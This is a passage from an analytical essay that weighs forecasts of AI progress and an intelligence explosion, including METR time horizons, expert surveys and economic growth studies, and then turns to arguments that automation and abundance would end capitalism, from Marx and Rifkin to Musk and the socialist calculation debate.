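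METR finds that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months and the ratio between the two is like GPT-5's, the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by about 17 months. But METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks. Reliability matters less for an AI researcher, who can run an experiment ten times and keep the version that passes its tests, than for a surgeon, who cannot. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against the automation of the economy than against an intelligence explosion.

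In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve quickly. They treat inventing methods, building products and spreading those products through the economy as separate steps. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around them.

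Their own research shows why rising benchmark scores do not refute this. They helped create CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. Anthropic notes that agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The early failures did not reflect a lasting limit, but reproducing a paper with the code supplied is much easier than deciding what to study.

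The slow adoption of AI is a good objection to forecasts of explosive economic growth, but a weaker one to forecasts of a feedback loop inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools within weeks and don't need customers' permission. The loop still depends on outside supplies of chips, electricity and money. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

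### What a short trend can say about the 2040s

Extrapolating the trend in time horizons gives a rough date for AI that could do a project that takes a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours. Growing from 16 hours in spring 2026 to 2,000 hours takes seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | Late 2027 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | Spring 2030 |
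| 33 months | 2045 |

Both measured trends reach a year-long horizon before the 2040s. For it to arrive in 2045 instead, each doubling would have to take nearly five times as long as the long-run average. That could happen if companies could no longer afford much larger computers, but the published horizons cannot be used to predict when, because they cover only about seven years and 2045 is nineteen years away.

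According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will stall because it has seen no flattening so far, but this is weak evidence that progress will continue for the nineteen years to 2045. METR declines to fit an S-curve to its own data because tiny differences in the early points would produce very different ceilings. The evidence on feedback covers an even shorter period, since METR's comparison at Anthropic rests on a single year of faster progress. A few more years of the same measurements would be much better evidence of whether the feedback loop is getting stronger than an extrapolation from that one year to 2045.

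## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

AI researchers and skilled forecasters can weigh evidence that no single trend or model includes, and their answers are the most common source of dates in the 2040s. But nearly all the survey questions are about when AI will match or outperform people at work, so the answers are forecasts of some version of AGI, which would not necessarily lead to a singularity.

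### Dates for human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom (2016) published the best-known early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they sent it to attendees of two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 170 of the 549 people replied. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040 among people at a conference on AGI and 2050 among the most-cited researchers. Among all respondents, the median date for a 90% chance was 2075.

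AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 wave. AI Impacts ran the latest wave in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the panel's first forecasts for AGI.

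| Asked | Respondents | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 AI researchers and conference attendees | AI can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors of AI papers | Same | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on the forecasting panel | A commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

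The definitions differ more than the dates do. Matching a typical person in most professions is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone. The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' date, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work and so should be easier to meet.

The panel's median date of 2050 is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining this probability with the panel's conditional dates gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the date with even odds in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

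Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, expect earlier dates. In July 2026, about 1,900 users put its "first general AI system" at October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. A machine could pass these tests and still be poor at many jobs, which probably explains part of the gap between Metaculus and the panel. Metaculus forecasts have also changed a great deal. In 2020 the median was about fifty years away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

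The AI Futures Project's dates, which come from a few forecasters with a detailed model rather than from a survey, are earlier still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers work without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

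Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they think implies that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their methods produce dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of the methods extrapolate from a short run of data about one company, so the agreement between them is weak evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi welcomed the change of direction but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

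In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A poll this small is weak evidence of what the whole field thinks. The definition is also loose, so it is unsurprising that some researchers think AGI is already here.

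### From human-level AI to a singularity

In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences about an argument for an intelligence explosion, similar to Good's. The argument was that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Half of the respondents thought this was unlikely (24%) or quite unlikely (26%) to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chance was about even, and 29% thought it was likely (17%) or quite likely (12%). They answered years before language models could write useful software, so the results are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

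Müller and Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that it would come within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. If human-level AI arrived in 2045, these answers would make superintelligence likely by 2075 but unlikely before 2050. In the models of AI research, by contrast, an intelligence explosion follows full automation within about two years if the central estimates are right. People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can therefore disagree by decades about when a singularity would follow.

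The forecasting panel answered one question that is nearly about a singularity by 2040. The question used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of ranking with agriculture, and an 11% chance of reaching the top level, which Silver illustrates with the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave AI an 8.5% chance of reaching the top level. Both groups had raised their expectations since the summer of 2025, superforecasters more than experts.

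### Growth forecasts in 2026

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts were paid by the hour.

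Respondents first forecast American economic growth taking everything into account, then forecast it again under three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. AI has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people, but the scenarios describe only what it can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly it would be adopted.

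The table gives the median forecasts of annual growth. Karger and colleagues combined the company employees and policy researchers into one group of AI experts.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI | 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
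| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Karger and colleagues summarise the experts' forecast under rapid AI progress as economic growth of about 4% a year. The American economy grew that fast between 1951 and 1973, although its population was growing faster then. In the same scenario, economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly ten million fewer people in the labour force, to AI.

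All of these medians and the typical upper estimates are far below the 30% that defines explosive growth. To stop a few forecasts from dominating, Karger and colleagues counted any growth above 10% as 10% when they pooled the full range of answers, so the pooled results cannot show how likely the experts thought explosive growth was. Under rapid progress, the AI experts' pooled forecasts reach that cap at the 90th percentile, and some of these experts predicted much faster growth.

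### Strong AI with ordinary growth

Doubts about AI progress explain only part of the low growth forecasts. On average, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, but only a 14% chance of rapid progress. If they became certain of rapid progress, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s would rise by just one percentage point.

In their written explanations, economists most often pointed to slow and uneven adoption of AI. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres to limit AI deployment. Some thought that if AI progressed rapidly, mass departures from the workforce, social unrest or a catastrophe could reduce growth. These reasons are compatible with Jones's argument about weak links.

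An overall growth forecast of 2.5% also assumes more help from AI than it seems to. An ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change would all reduce growth, so AI could contribute a good deal even if the growth rate looks unchanged. Two long-run forecasts by official bodies put American growth in the late 2040s at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists in the survey therefore expect something to add about a percentage point.

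The forecast for rapid progress is harder to accept because it implies that the economy in 2050 would be only 25% larger than under the overall forecast, twenty years after machines had become better than people at most tasks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, fully automating a tenth of tasks would raise output that much if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If tasks could not replace one another at all, automating a fifth would have the same effect. The formula is optimistic about the supply of machine labour, but the economists must still be assuming either very slow adoption or bottlenecks more severe than those in the model. Slow adoption is plausible for a new kind of factory, but less so for software that costs no more than a worker and needs little supervision.

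Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they have different views on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they have different views on how fast AI will improve. This limits how much authority AI researchers have on the subject, since they may understand how a model works without knowing how quickly a hospital will reorganise itself around one. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue more generally that disputes over whether AGI would transform society depend largely on assumptions about history and technological change.

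Economists were also more worried about large changes than their median forecasts suggest. Korinek and Brynjolfsson helped to organise "We Must Act Now", an open statement that Acemoglu signed in July 2026. Other signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that the resulting transformation could be comparable to the Industrial Revolution but far faster, bringing large job losses as well as gains in living standards. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing people.

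These warnings describe what may happen without giving probabilities, so an economist who thinks a transformation is unlikely could still sign the statement and forecast growth of 2.5%. The statement shows that many economists take the possibility of a transformation seriously, but it doesn't show that most of them expect one.

### Wording and selection

AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the latest wave, the median answer was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. These answers contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation.

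Portfolio notes that the team that ran the survey doesn't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that people who get the occupation version first consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then name one that they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about these hard cases may make full automation seem more remote. Researchers from the same population put full automation either in the 2040s or at the end of the century, depending on the question, which is a serious problem for anyone who cites these surveys as support for a date in the 2040s. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have quoted the earlier dates far more often and recommends combining both sets of answers.

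Readers can also misinterpret survey results. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute had actually asked what share of its panel would choose the rapid scenario as the best description of AI in 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its own report after readers complained. Such a share can differ greatly from a probability, since an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would see no chance of a majority choosing it.

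Respondents may not be typical either. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to its latest survey and got replies from about 10%. AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. Those people have seen unreleased models and might give earlier dates. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, since people who expect little from a field are less likely to work in it. The mix of respondents can matter a great deal. In the survey published in 2017, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74.

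The growth study had an even lower response rate, with about 3% of the experts contacted (147 of 4,866) finishing the survey. Only two economists in the final sample came from the group of especially well-known ones, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which changed the growth forecasts only slightly, but such adjustments cannot correct for opinions that made people more or less willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

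### Misses in both directions

AI has often progressed faster than recent forecasts predicted. In 2022, experts in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached that standard in July 2025.

The panel may be making a similar mistake with METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The same experts expected an 8-hour horizon in 2030, but models will reach it in early 2027 even if horizons keep growing at the slower of METR's two trends, which doubles them every seven months.

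Other forecasts have predicted much faster progress than occurred. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and wrote in 1909 that the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Musk forecast AGI by 2025 and then by 2026.

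The forecasts that predicted dates too late mostly concern specific tests, while those that predicted dates too early concern general ability. Correcting the survey dates by moving them earlier is therefore risky. People who expected AI to take longer to solve olympiad problems may also be underestimating how much more progress it needs to do every job.

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions within a year. Its original scenario, published in April 2025, had AI automating research in 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The group said that press reports had exaggerated the change by comparing its earlier most likely dates with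 its new medians.

By April 2026, the dates were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than he expected. The November update then moved Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, and few forecasters publish their revisions so openly. But one update moved a date by about three years, and the next could move it by as much again.

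### Dates within a forecaster's lifetime

Some critics suspect that people choose dates they hope to live to see. In 1993, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked at colleagues' predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers and found that the dates fell around each colleague's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly later proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict the technologies they hope for will arrive at the last moment they could still benefit from them.

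In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 predictions of human-level AI to test the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters place such advances near the end of their own expected lives. Many of the predicted dates fell well before or after that point, so the law fails as a general rule, though it may still describe some people. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045 and hopes that medicine will keep him alive until then.

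Armstrong and Sotala also found that more than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. A date in that range is close enough to be exciting but too far away for anyone to check soon.

AI Impacts' surveys have not followed this pattern so far. The median date for machines that can do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. If researchers had kept AI at a fixed distance, the date would have moved eight years later from 2016 to 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The 2024 median is within Armstrong and Sotala's range, though, so the next few waves will be a better test of whether researchers are tracking progress or have settled on a comfortable distance.

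## The argument that abundance would end capitalism

Capitalism would not necessarily end if machines could do every job by the 2040s. Writers who think it would end make two arguments, one about labour and one about prices.

| Labour version | Price version |
|---|---|
| Machines come to do nearly all work. | Technology brings the marginal cost of most goods close to zero. |
| People can no longer live by selling their labour. | Competition pushes prices down to marginal cost. |
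| Without wages, people cannot buy what the machines make. | Firms can no longer make a profit. |
| An economy built on wage labour breaks down. | Private production for the market stops. |

Neither argument needs a singularity. Both need only machines that are cheap and capable enough, however slowly they arrive.

### Marx on machines

The usual source for the labour version is Karl Marx's *The Fragment on Machines*, a passage from his notebooks of 1858. In Marx's account, employers profit from surplus labour, the hours people work beyond those needed to pay for their upkeep. To increase these hours, employers bring in machines that reduce the labour each product takes. Production comes to depend mainly on science, and the worker becomes a "watchman and regulator" beside the machinery. But capitalism still measures wealth in labour time. Marx concludes that once labour is no longer the main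 source of wealth, "production based on exchange value breaks down".

A few pages after that sentence, Marx adds that workers "must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", so somebody has to carry out a change of ownership. Without this addition, the sentence looks like a prediction that technology will end capitalism by itself. He also thinks that machines make people work longer under capitalism, because employers turn the time saved into more surplus labour. He calls human labour indispensable even in highly mechanised production, so he isn't describing full automation.

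The Marx scholar Michael Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, traces the breakdown claim to a one-sided theory of crisis and to basic concepts that Marx had not yet worked out. He thinks Marx had overcome both problems by the time he wrote *Capital* (1867), where saving labour is a source of profit. Suppose people work ten hours a day and cover their wages in five. If machines halve the labour needed to make the goods workers buy, two and a half hours will pay for the same standard of living, and the employer's share of the day rises from five hours to seven and a half. *Marx against Marx* also treats the passage as atypical of Marx's thought. The passage is therefore weak support for the view that mechanisation will destroy capitalism.

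The calculation in *Capital* still depends on human labour, though. If machines did all the work, there would be no surplus labour and, under Marx's theory, no profit, because he held that only labour creates new value. Most economists reject this theory. The owner of a machine can charge for its output as long as customers want it and cannot get it more cheaply elsewhere.

### An economy without wages

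Free-market critics deny that people would run out of work. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, accepts that AI will push prices down but points out that about 300 years of labour-saving machines have not reduced the number of jobs. In its main example, people bought more translation as AI made it cheaper, and some translators moved into legal and medical work that still needed human oversight. The article also predicts that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, partly because customers like dealing with other people.

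The historical record is good evidence about machines that leave people something else to do, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do everything. Comparative advantage could keep people employed even if machines were better at every task, because it can be profitable to leave people the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest. But those jobs might no longer support a household. If a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $2, an employer who cares only about the result won't pay the person much more than that.

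The weakest claim in the labour version is that firms would collapse for lack of customers. Owners of machines could sell to one another and spend their profits on yachts, rockets and more machines. Such an economy could keep running even if most people were excluded from it. Or governments could tax the owners and send everyone a cheque. In both cases, private ownership and profit would continue after wage labour had ended.

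The labour version works better as a political forecast. A majority with no wages would have a strong reason to vote for redistribution or public ownership. Their success would depend on how much power they still had once nobody needed their work.

### Rifkin and Mason on free goods

Jeremy Rifkin, an American social theorist, made the best-known case for the price version in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). He argued that competition forces firms to adopt better technology until an extra unit costs almost nothing to produce, so prices fall and profits disappear. This had already partly happened with music and online courses, and he expected solar power and 3D printing to extend it to physical goods. People would increasingly produce and share things outside the market, in what he called the collaborative commons. He thought the commons would organise most economic life by about 2050,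 with capitalism surviving in niches.

The British journalist Paul Mason combined this argument with Marx's in *Postcapitalism* (2015). He argued that information undermines the market's ability to set prices because anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and that firms survive only by building monopolies. He pointed to Wikipedia, which volunteers write, as an early example of production without a market. Mason wanted governments to introduce a basic income and to break up monopolies or take them into public ownership, because he did not expect the transition from capitalism to complete itself.

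The difficulty for both writers is the cost of the first copy. Suppose a program costs $10 million to write and nothing to copy, and a million people want it. If each pays $10, the developer recovers the cost. If rivals can copy the program freely, the price falls to zero, the developer loses $10 million, and nobody writes the next one. So a firm needs some protection from competition, or someone else must pay for the first copy.

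The economists Brad DeLong and Lawrence Summers set out this problem in 2001 and concluded that temporary monopolies would be needed to reward innovation. Rifkin discusses their paper but concludes that the market is the wrong institution for such goods. The same arithmetic is compatible with both conclusions, but experience so far favours DeLong and Summers. Software has cost almost nothing to copy for decades, and software companies are among the most profitable in the world. Volunteers have also produced excellent free software, though companies now pay many of the programmers who maintain it.

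The price version of the argument is weaker still for physical goods. Another unit of electricity from an existing solar panel costs almost nothing because sunshine is free. But unlike a song, which can be copied without limit, a panel has limited output, so supplying another household means making and installing another panel. Robots could make panels much cheaper, but the panels would still need land and materials.

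### Abundance as a political programme

Other writers on the left treat abundance as an opportunity that a political movement would have to use. Among the first was the American anarchist Murray Bookchin, who asked what modern machines could do for human freedom in *Towards a Liberatory Technology* (1965) and developed the idea in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1968). He thought the technology of his time could already end most toil. If he was right, capitalism has coexisted with the means of abundance for sixty years. RevoltLib's *Father of Social Ecology and Anarcho-Communalism* explains that by "post-scarcity" he meant both material abundance and an ecological, rational society whose members were free and secure. He wanted to abolish all hierarchy, including the state and private property, and he expected a revolution to do it.

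In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams demand full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. They treat full automation as a demand because firms have little reason to buy machines while labour is cheap. A basic income would let people refuse bad jobs, which would raise wages and make machines worth buying. They mainly want to end people's dependence on wages, and propose to do it through a long campaign for influence like the one that free-market economists ran after the Second World War.

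Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) relies most on future technology. He expects the collapse in the price of information to spread to labour, energy, minerals, health and food, through AI, solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing and meat grown from cells. Firms would try to keep these goods artificially scarce, so he proposes free public services, worker-owned businesses and public control of investment. One good after another would then stop being produced for profit and sold in markets. Even this programme doesn't require machines that redesign themselves, though it depends on asteroid mining, which no company has yet made to work.

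Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, begins *Four Futures* (2016) by assuming that machines can do all the work. He then asks what would follow, depending on whether resources are plentiful and whether people are equal.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism | Rentism |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

Under communism, as e-flux summarises it, people's main problem would be how to spend their days. Under socialism, climate change and shortages would still impose burdens, but people would share them on terms they had agreed to. Under rentism, the technology for abundance exists, but an elite monopolises it. P2P Foundation's *Four Futures* notes that the elite's income would come from rents on property, especially intellectual property, rather than from labour. Frase suggests, in a point the New Statesman highlights, that some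 human work might survive even then because powerful people enjoy having power over others. In exterminism, the worst case, resources are scarce and the rich no longer need the poor even as workers, so they have little reason to keep them alive.

Frase's grid is useful because it separates what machines can produce from who gets it. But it also counts against his claim, as reported in Verso Books' description of *Four Futures*, that technology and environmental threats will inevitably push society beyond capitalism. A rentist society would still have private owners who produce for profit, and many people would call it capitalism with fewer workers. A reviewer in Commonweal objected instead that an account of life without scarcity may no longer be political economy but "pure politics". That criticism applies to strong abundance, where there is nothing left to ration, but not to Frase's account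 of scarcity.

### Abundance according to the technology industry

Futurists in the technology industry expect similar abundance but mostly want to keep private ownership. Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, argued with Steven Kotler in *Abundance* (2012) that entrepreneurs could help meet everyone's basic needs within a generation. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that nanotechnology would make physical products so cheap that nearly all their value would lie in their designs, and that the law should keep protecting intellectual property. In 2018 he forecast a basic income in rich countries by the early 2030s. Together these forecasts describe an economy close to Frase's rentism, but with a basic income.

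Musk has made the most specific claims. On 19 November 2025, he told an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional in perhaps 10 or 20 years, comparing it to growing vegetables at home when shops sell them. Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades* also reports his guess that money will eventually "stop being relevant", although electricity and mass will still be limited. In January 2026, on Diamandis's podcast, he advised people not to worry about saving for a retirement 10 or 20 years away, according to NDTV Profit's *'Universal High Income'*. By July he was predicting that money would stop mattering in 2036, according to Ramesh's (2026) *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*.

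In September, Musk told the state-owned China Media Group that robots would build a castle for anyone who wanted one. He expected a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. Fore (2026) observes in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future* that Musk has made similar predictions for years and keeps moving the date back.

Economists interviewed by Fortune (2026) mostly questioned the timing and the politics. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania agrees that full automation is the future of labour but doubts Musk's dates, because robots remain expensive and highly specialised, although the price of running AI has fallen quickly. Samuel Solomon of Temple University thinks finding the political will to share the gains is a separate problem from creating them. In an April 2026 post on X, Musk proposed sharing the gains through a "universal HIGH INCOME"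 paid by federal cheque.

According to the post, the cheques would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase output much faster than the money supply. Colliander (2026) reports in *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* that, by the same reasoning, prices could fall sharply if output grows that fast and nobody hands out money. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, replied that the scheme would bankrupt any government that tried it (quoted in Fox Business, *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*).

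Paying $50,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost $17 trillion, more than half of the country's present output and nearly as much as all its workers now earn. If machines had replaced those workers without reducing output, and taxes on the machines' owners paid for the cheques, the cheques would mostly restore the spending that wages used to support. Inflation would then be no more likely than it is today. If the government instead created the money while people were still earning wages, households would have trillions of dollars more to spend before the extra goods existed, and prices would soar. Musk's claim is therefore reasonable for a fully automated economy and wrong for the present one. The entrepreneur Pratyush Rai objected that people with equal cheques would still compete for the same houses and schools, which applies in both cases.

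Musk's claims also conflict with one another. A high income is useful only if money matters, so the two forecasts can both be right only if one follows the other. At the White House on 29 September, a reporter interrupted his promise of excellent medical care for everyone with "Not if they haven't got a job". Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, records Musk's reply that jobs "have always changed". But in an interview recorded in early August, he had told his biographer Walter Isaacson that AI and robots would be better than people at everything, which would do more than change jobs.

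The Isaacson interview is also the best evidence of which parts of capitalism Musk expects to survive. He said that people would measure value in mass and energy once currency became irrelevant. But a claim on energy that people can exchange for a castle is still money. Mint's *Will it come true?* reports that he also defended his fortune by saying he needs enough voting control of Tesla and SpaceX to remain in charge. Musk takes the idea of a world without money from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which nobody owns the superintelligent machines. His version eliminates wages and perhaps currency, but private owners still control the machines.

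### Benanav on automation

The economic historian Aaron Benanav shares the left's hopes for post-scarcity but thinks automation explains little of what has gone wrong with work. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he starts from the premise that employment growth in an industry roughly equals output growth minus productivity growth. If output grows by 6% a year and productivity by 5%, employment grows by 1%. If output growth later falls to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, employment shrinks by 1% a year, even though machines are replacing labour more slowly.

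Benanav argues that something like this happened in manufacturing from the 1970s. Too many countries had built factories to sell to the same world market, so output slowed, and no other sector grew fast enough to replace manufacturing. This led to insecure and badly paid work more often than to mass unemployment, because people without savings or benefits have to take whatever jobs they can find.

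The slowdown in American productivity growth since 1970 supports his account, because rapid automation should have made productivity grow faster. But the account explains past demand for labour and does not rule out a different cause in future. If AI begins to replace workers on a large scale, his equation should show productivity growing quickly while employment falls.

Benanav defines post-scarcity without reference to machines, as a social relationship in which nobody's survival is ever at stake in dealings with other people. A society could achieve it by guaranteeing everyone food, housing and care, and by sharing out the work this requires. It would be post-scarcity only in the weak sense, but it would need neither full automation nor a singularity. It would also have to decide who does which work and with what materials, without relying on profit to guide production.

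### Whether AI could plan an economy

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that no socialist economy could make such decisions rationally. His argument began the debate that Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. He mocked utopians who imagine that "roast pigeons will in some way fly into the mouths of the comrades", in a passage quoted in Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies*. If the state owns all machines and raw materials, he argued, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Planners who want a railway then cannot tell whether the steel would do more good in houses or tractors.

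The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves, raising them when a good ran short and lowering them when it piled up. By 1967 he thought a computer could replace this trial and error. Planners would give it the equations and "obtain the solution in less than a second".

Linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources, supports part of Lange's answer. Its solution gives each scarce input a "shadow price", the gain from having one more unit. If another tonne of steel would let the economy make goods worth $500 more, the shadow price of steel is $500. Even without a steel market, planners can therefore compare building a railway with building houses, if they know what each use requires and how much people value the results.

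Friedrich Hayek, Mises's younger colleague, argued that planners cannot collect that knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it doesn't exist until they have to choose. When steel becomes expensive, for example, a factory manager discovers how little of it the factory can get by with. Prices let people respond to a shortage without anyone knowing all the facts about it.

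AI has revived Lange's hope. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted that the planned economy would become "increasingly big" over the next three decades, to about 2046. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) quotes his reasoning that big data may let planners find "the invisible hand of the market". Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, reply that he repeats Lange's mistake of treating the economy as a problem of computation. They argue that more computing power cannot replace competition, because people discover what to produce by competing, and planners cannot be assumed to have that information already.

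Dapprich and Greenwood argue in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* that advances in computing do make a difference to the debate. They have a good case for familiar goods. Large retailers already use software to forecast demand and direct supplies, and a socialist planner could do the same while letting people choose among priced goods in shops. But retailers' systems buy their inputs at market prices, so their success doesn't show that planning would work without market prices.

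In ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil*, Benanav wants people to combine algorithms with protocols, agreed procedures for making decisions together, so that their practical knowledge and values shape production. He accepts much of Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, but not that only markets can use it. Boettke and Candela's objection is more serious for new products, because nobody has data on demand for something that doesn't exist. In a market, an inventor turned down by nine investors can ask a tenth. A planned economy would need several independent sources of funds to give inventors the same chance, and some way to decide which of those sources should get more money after a failure.

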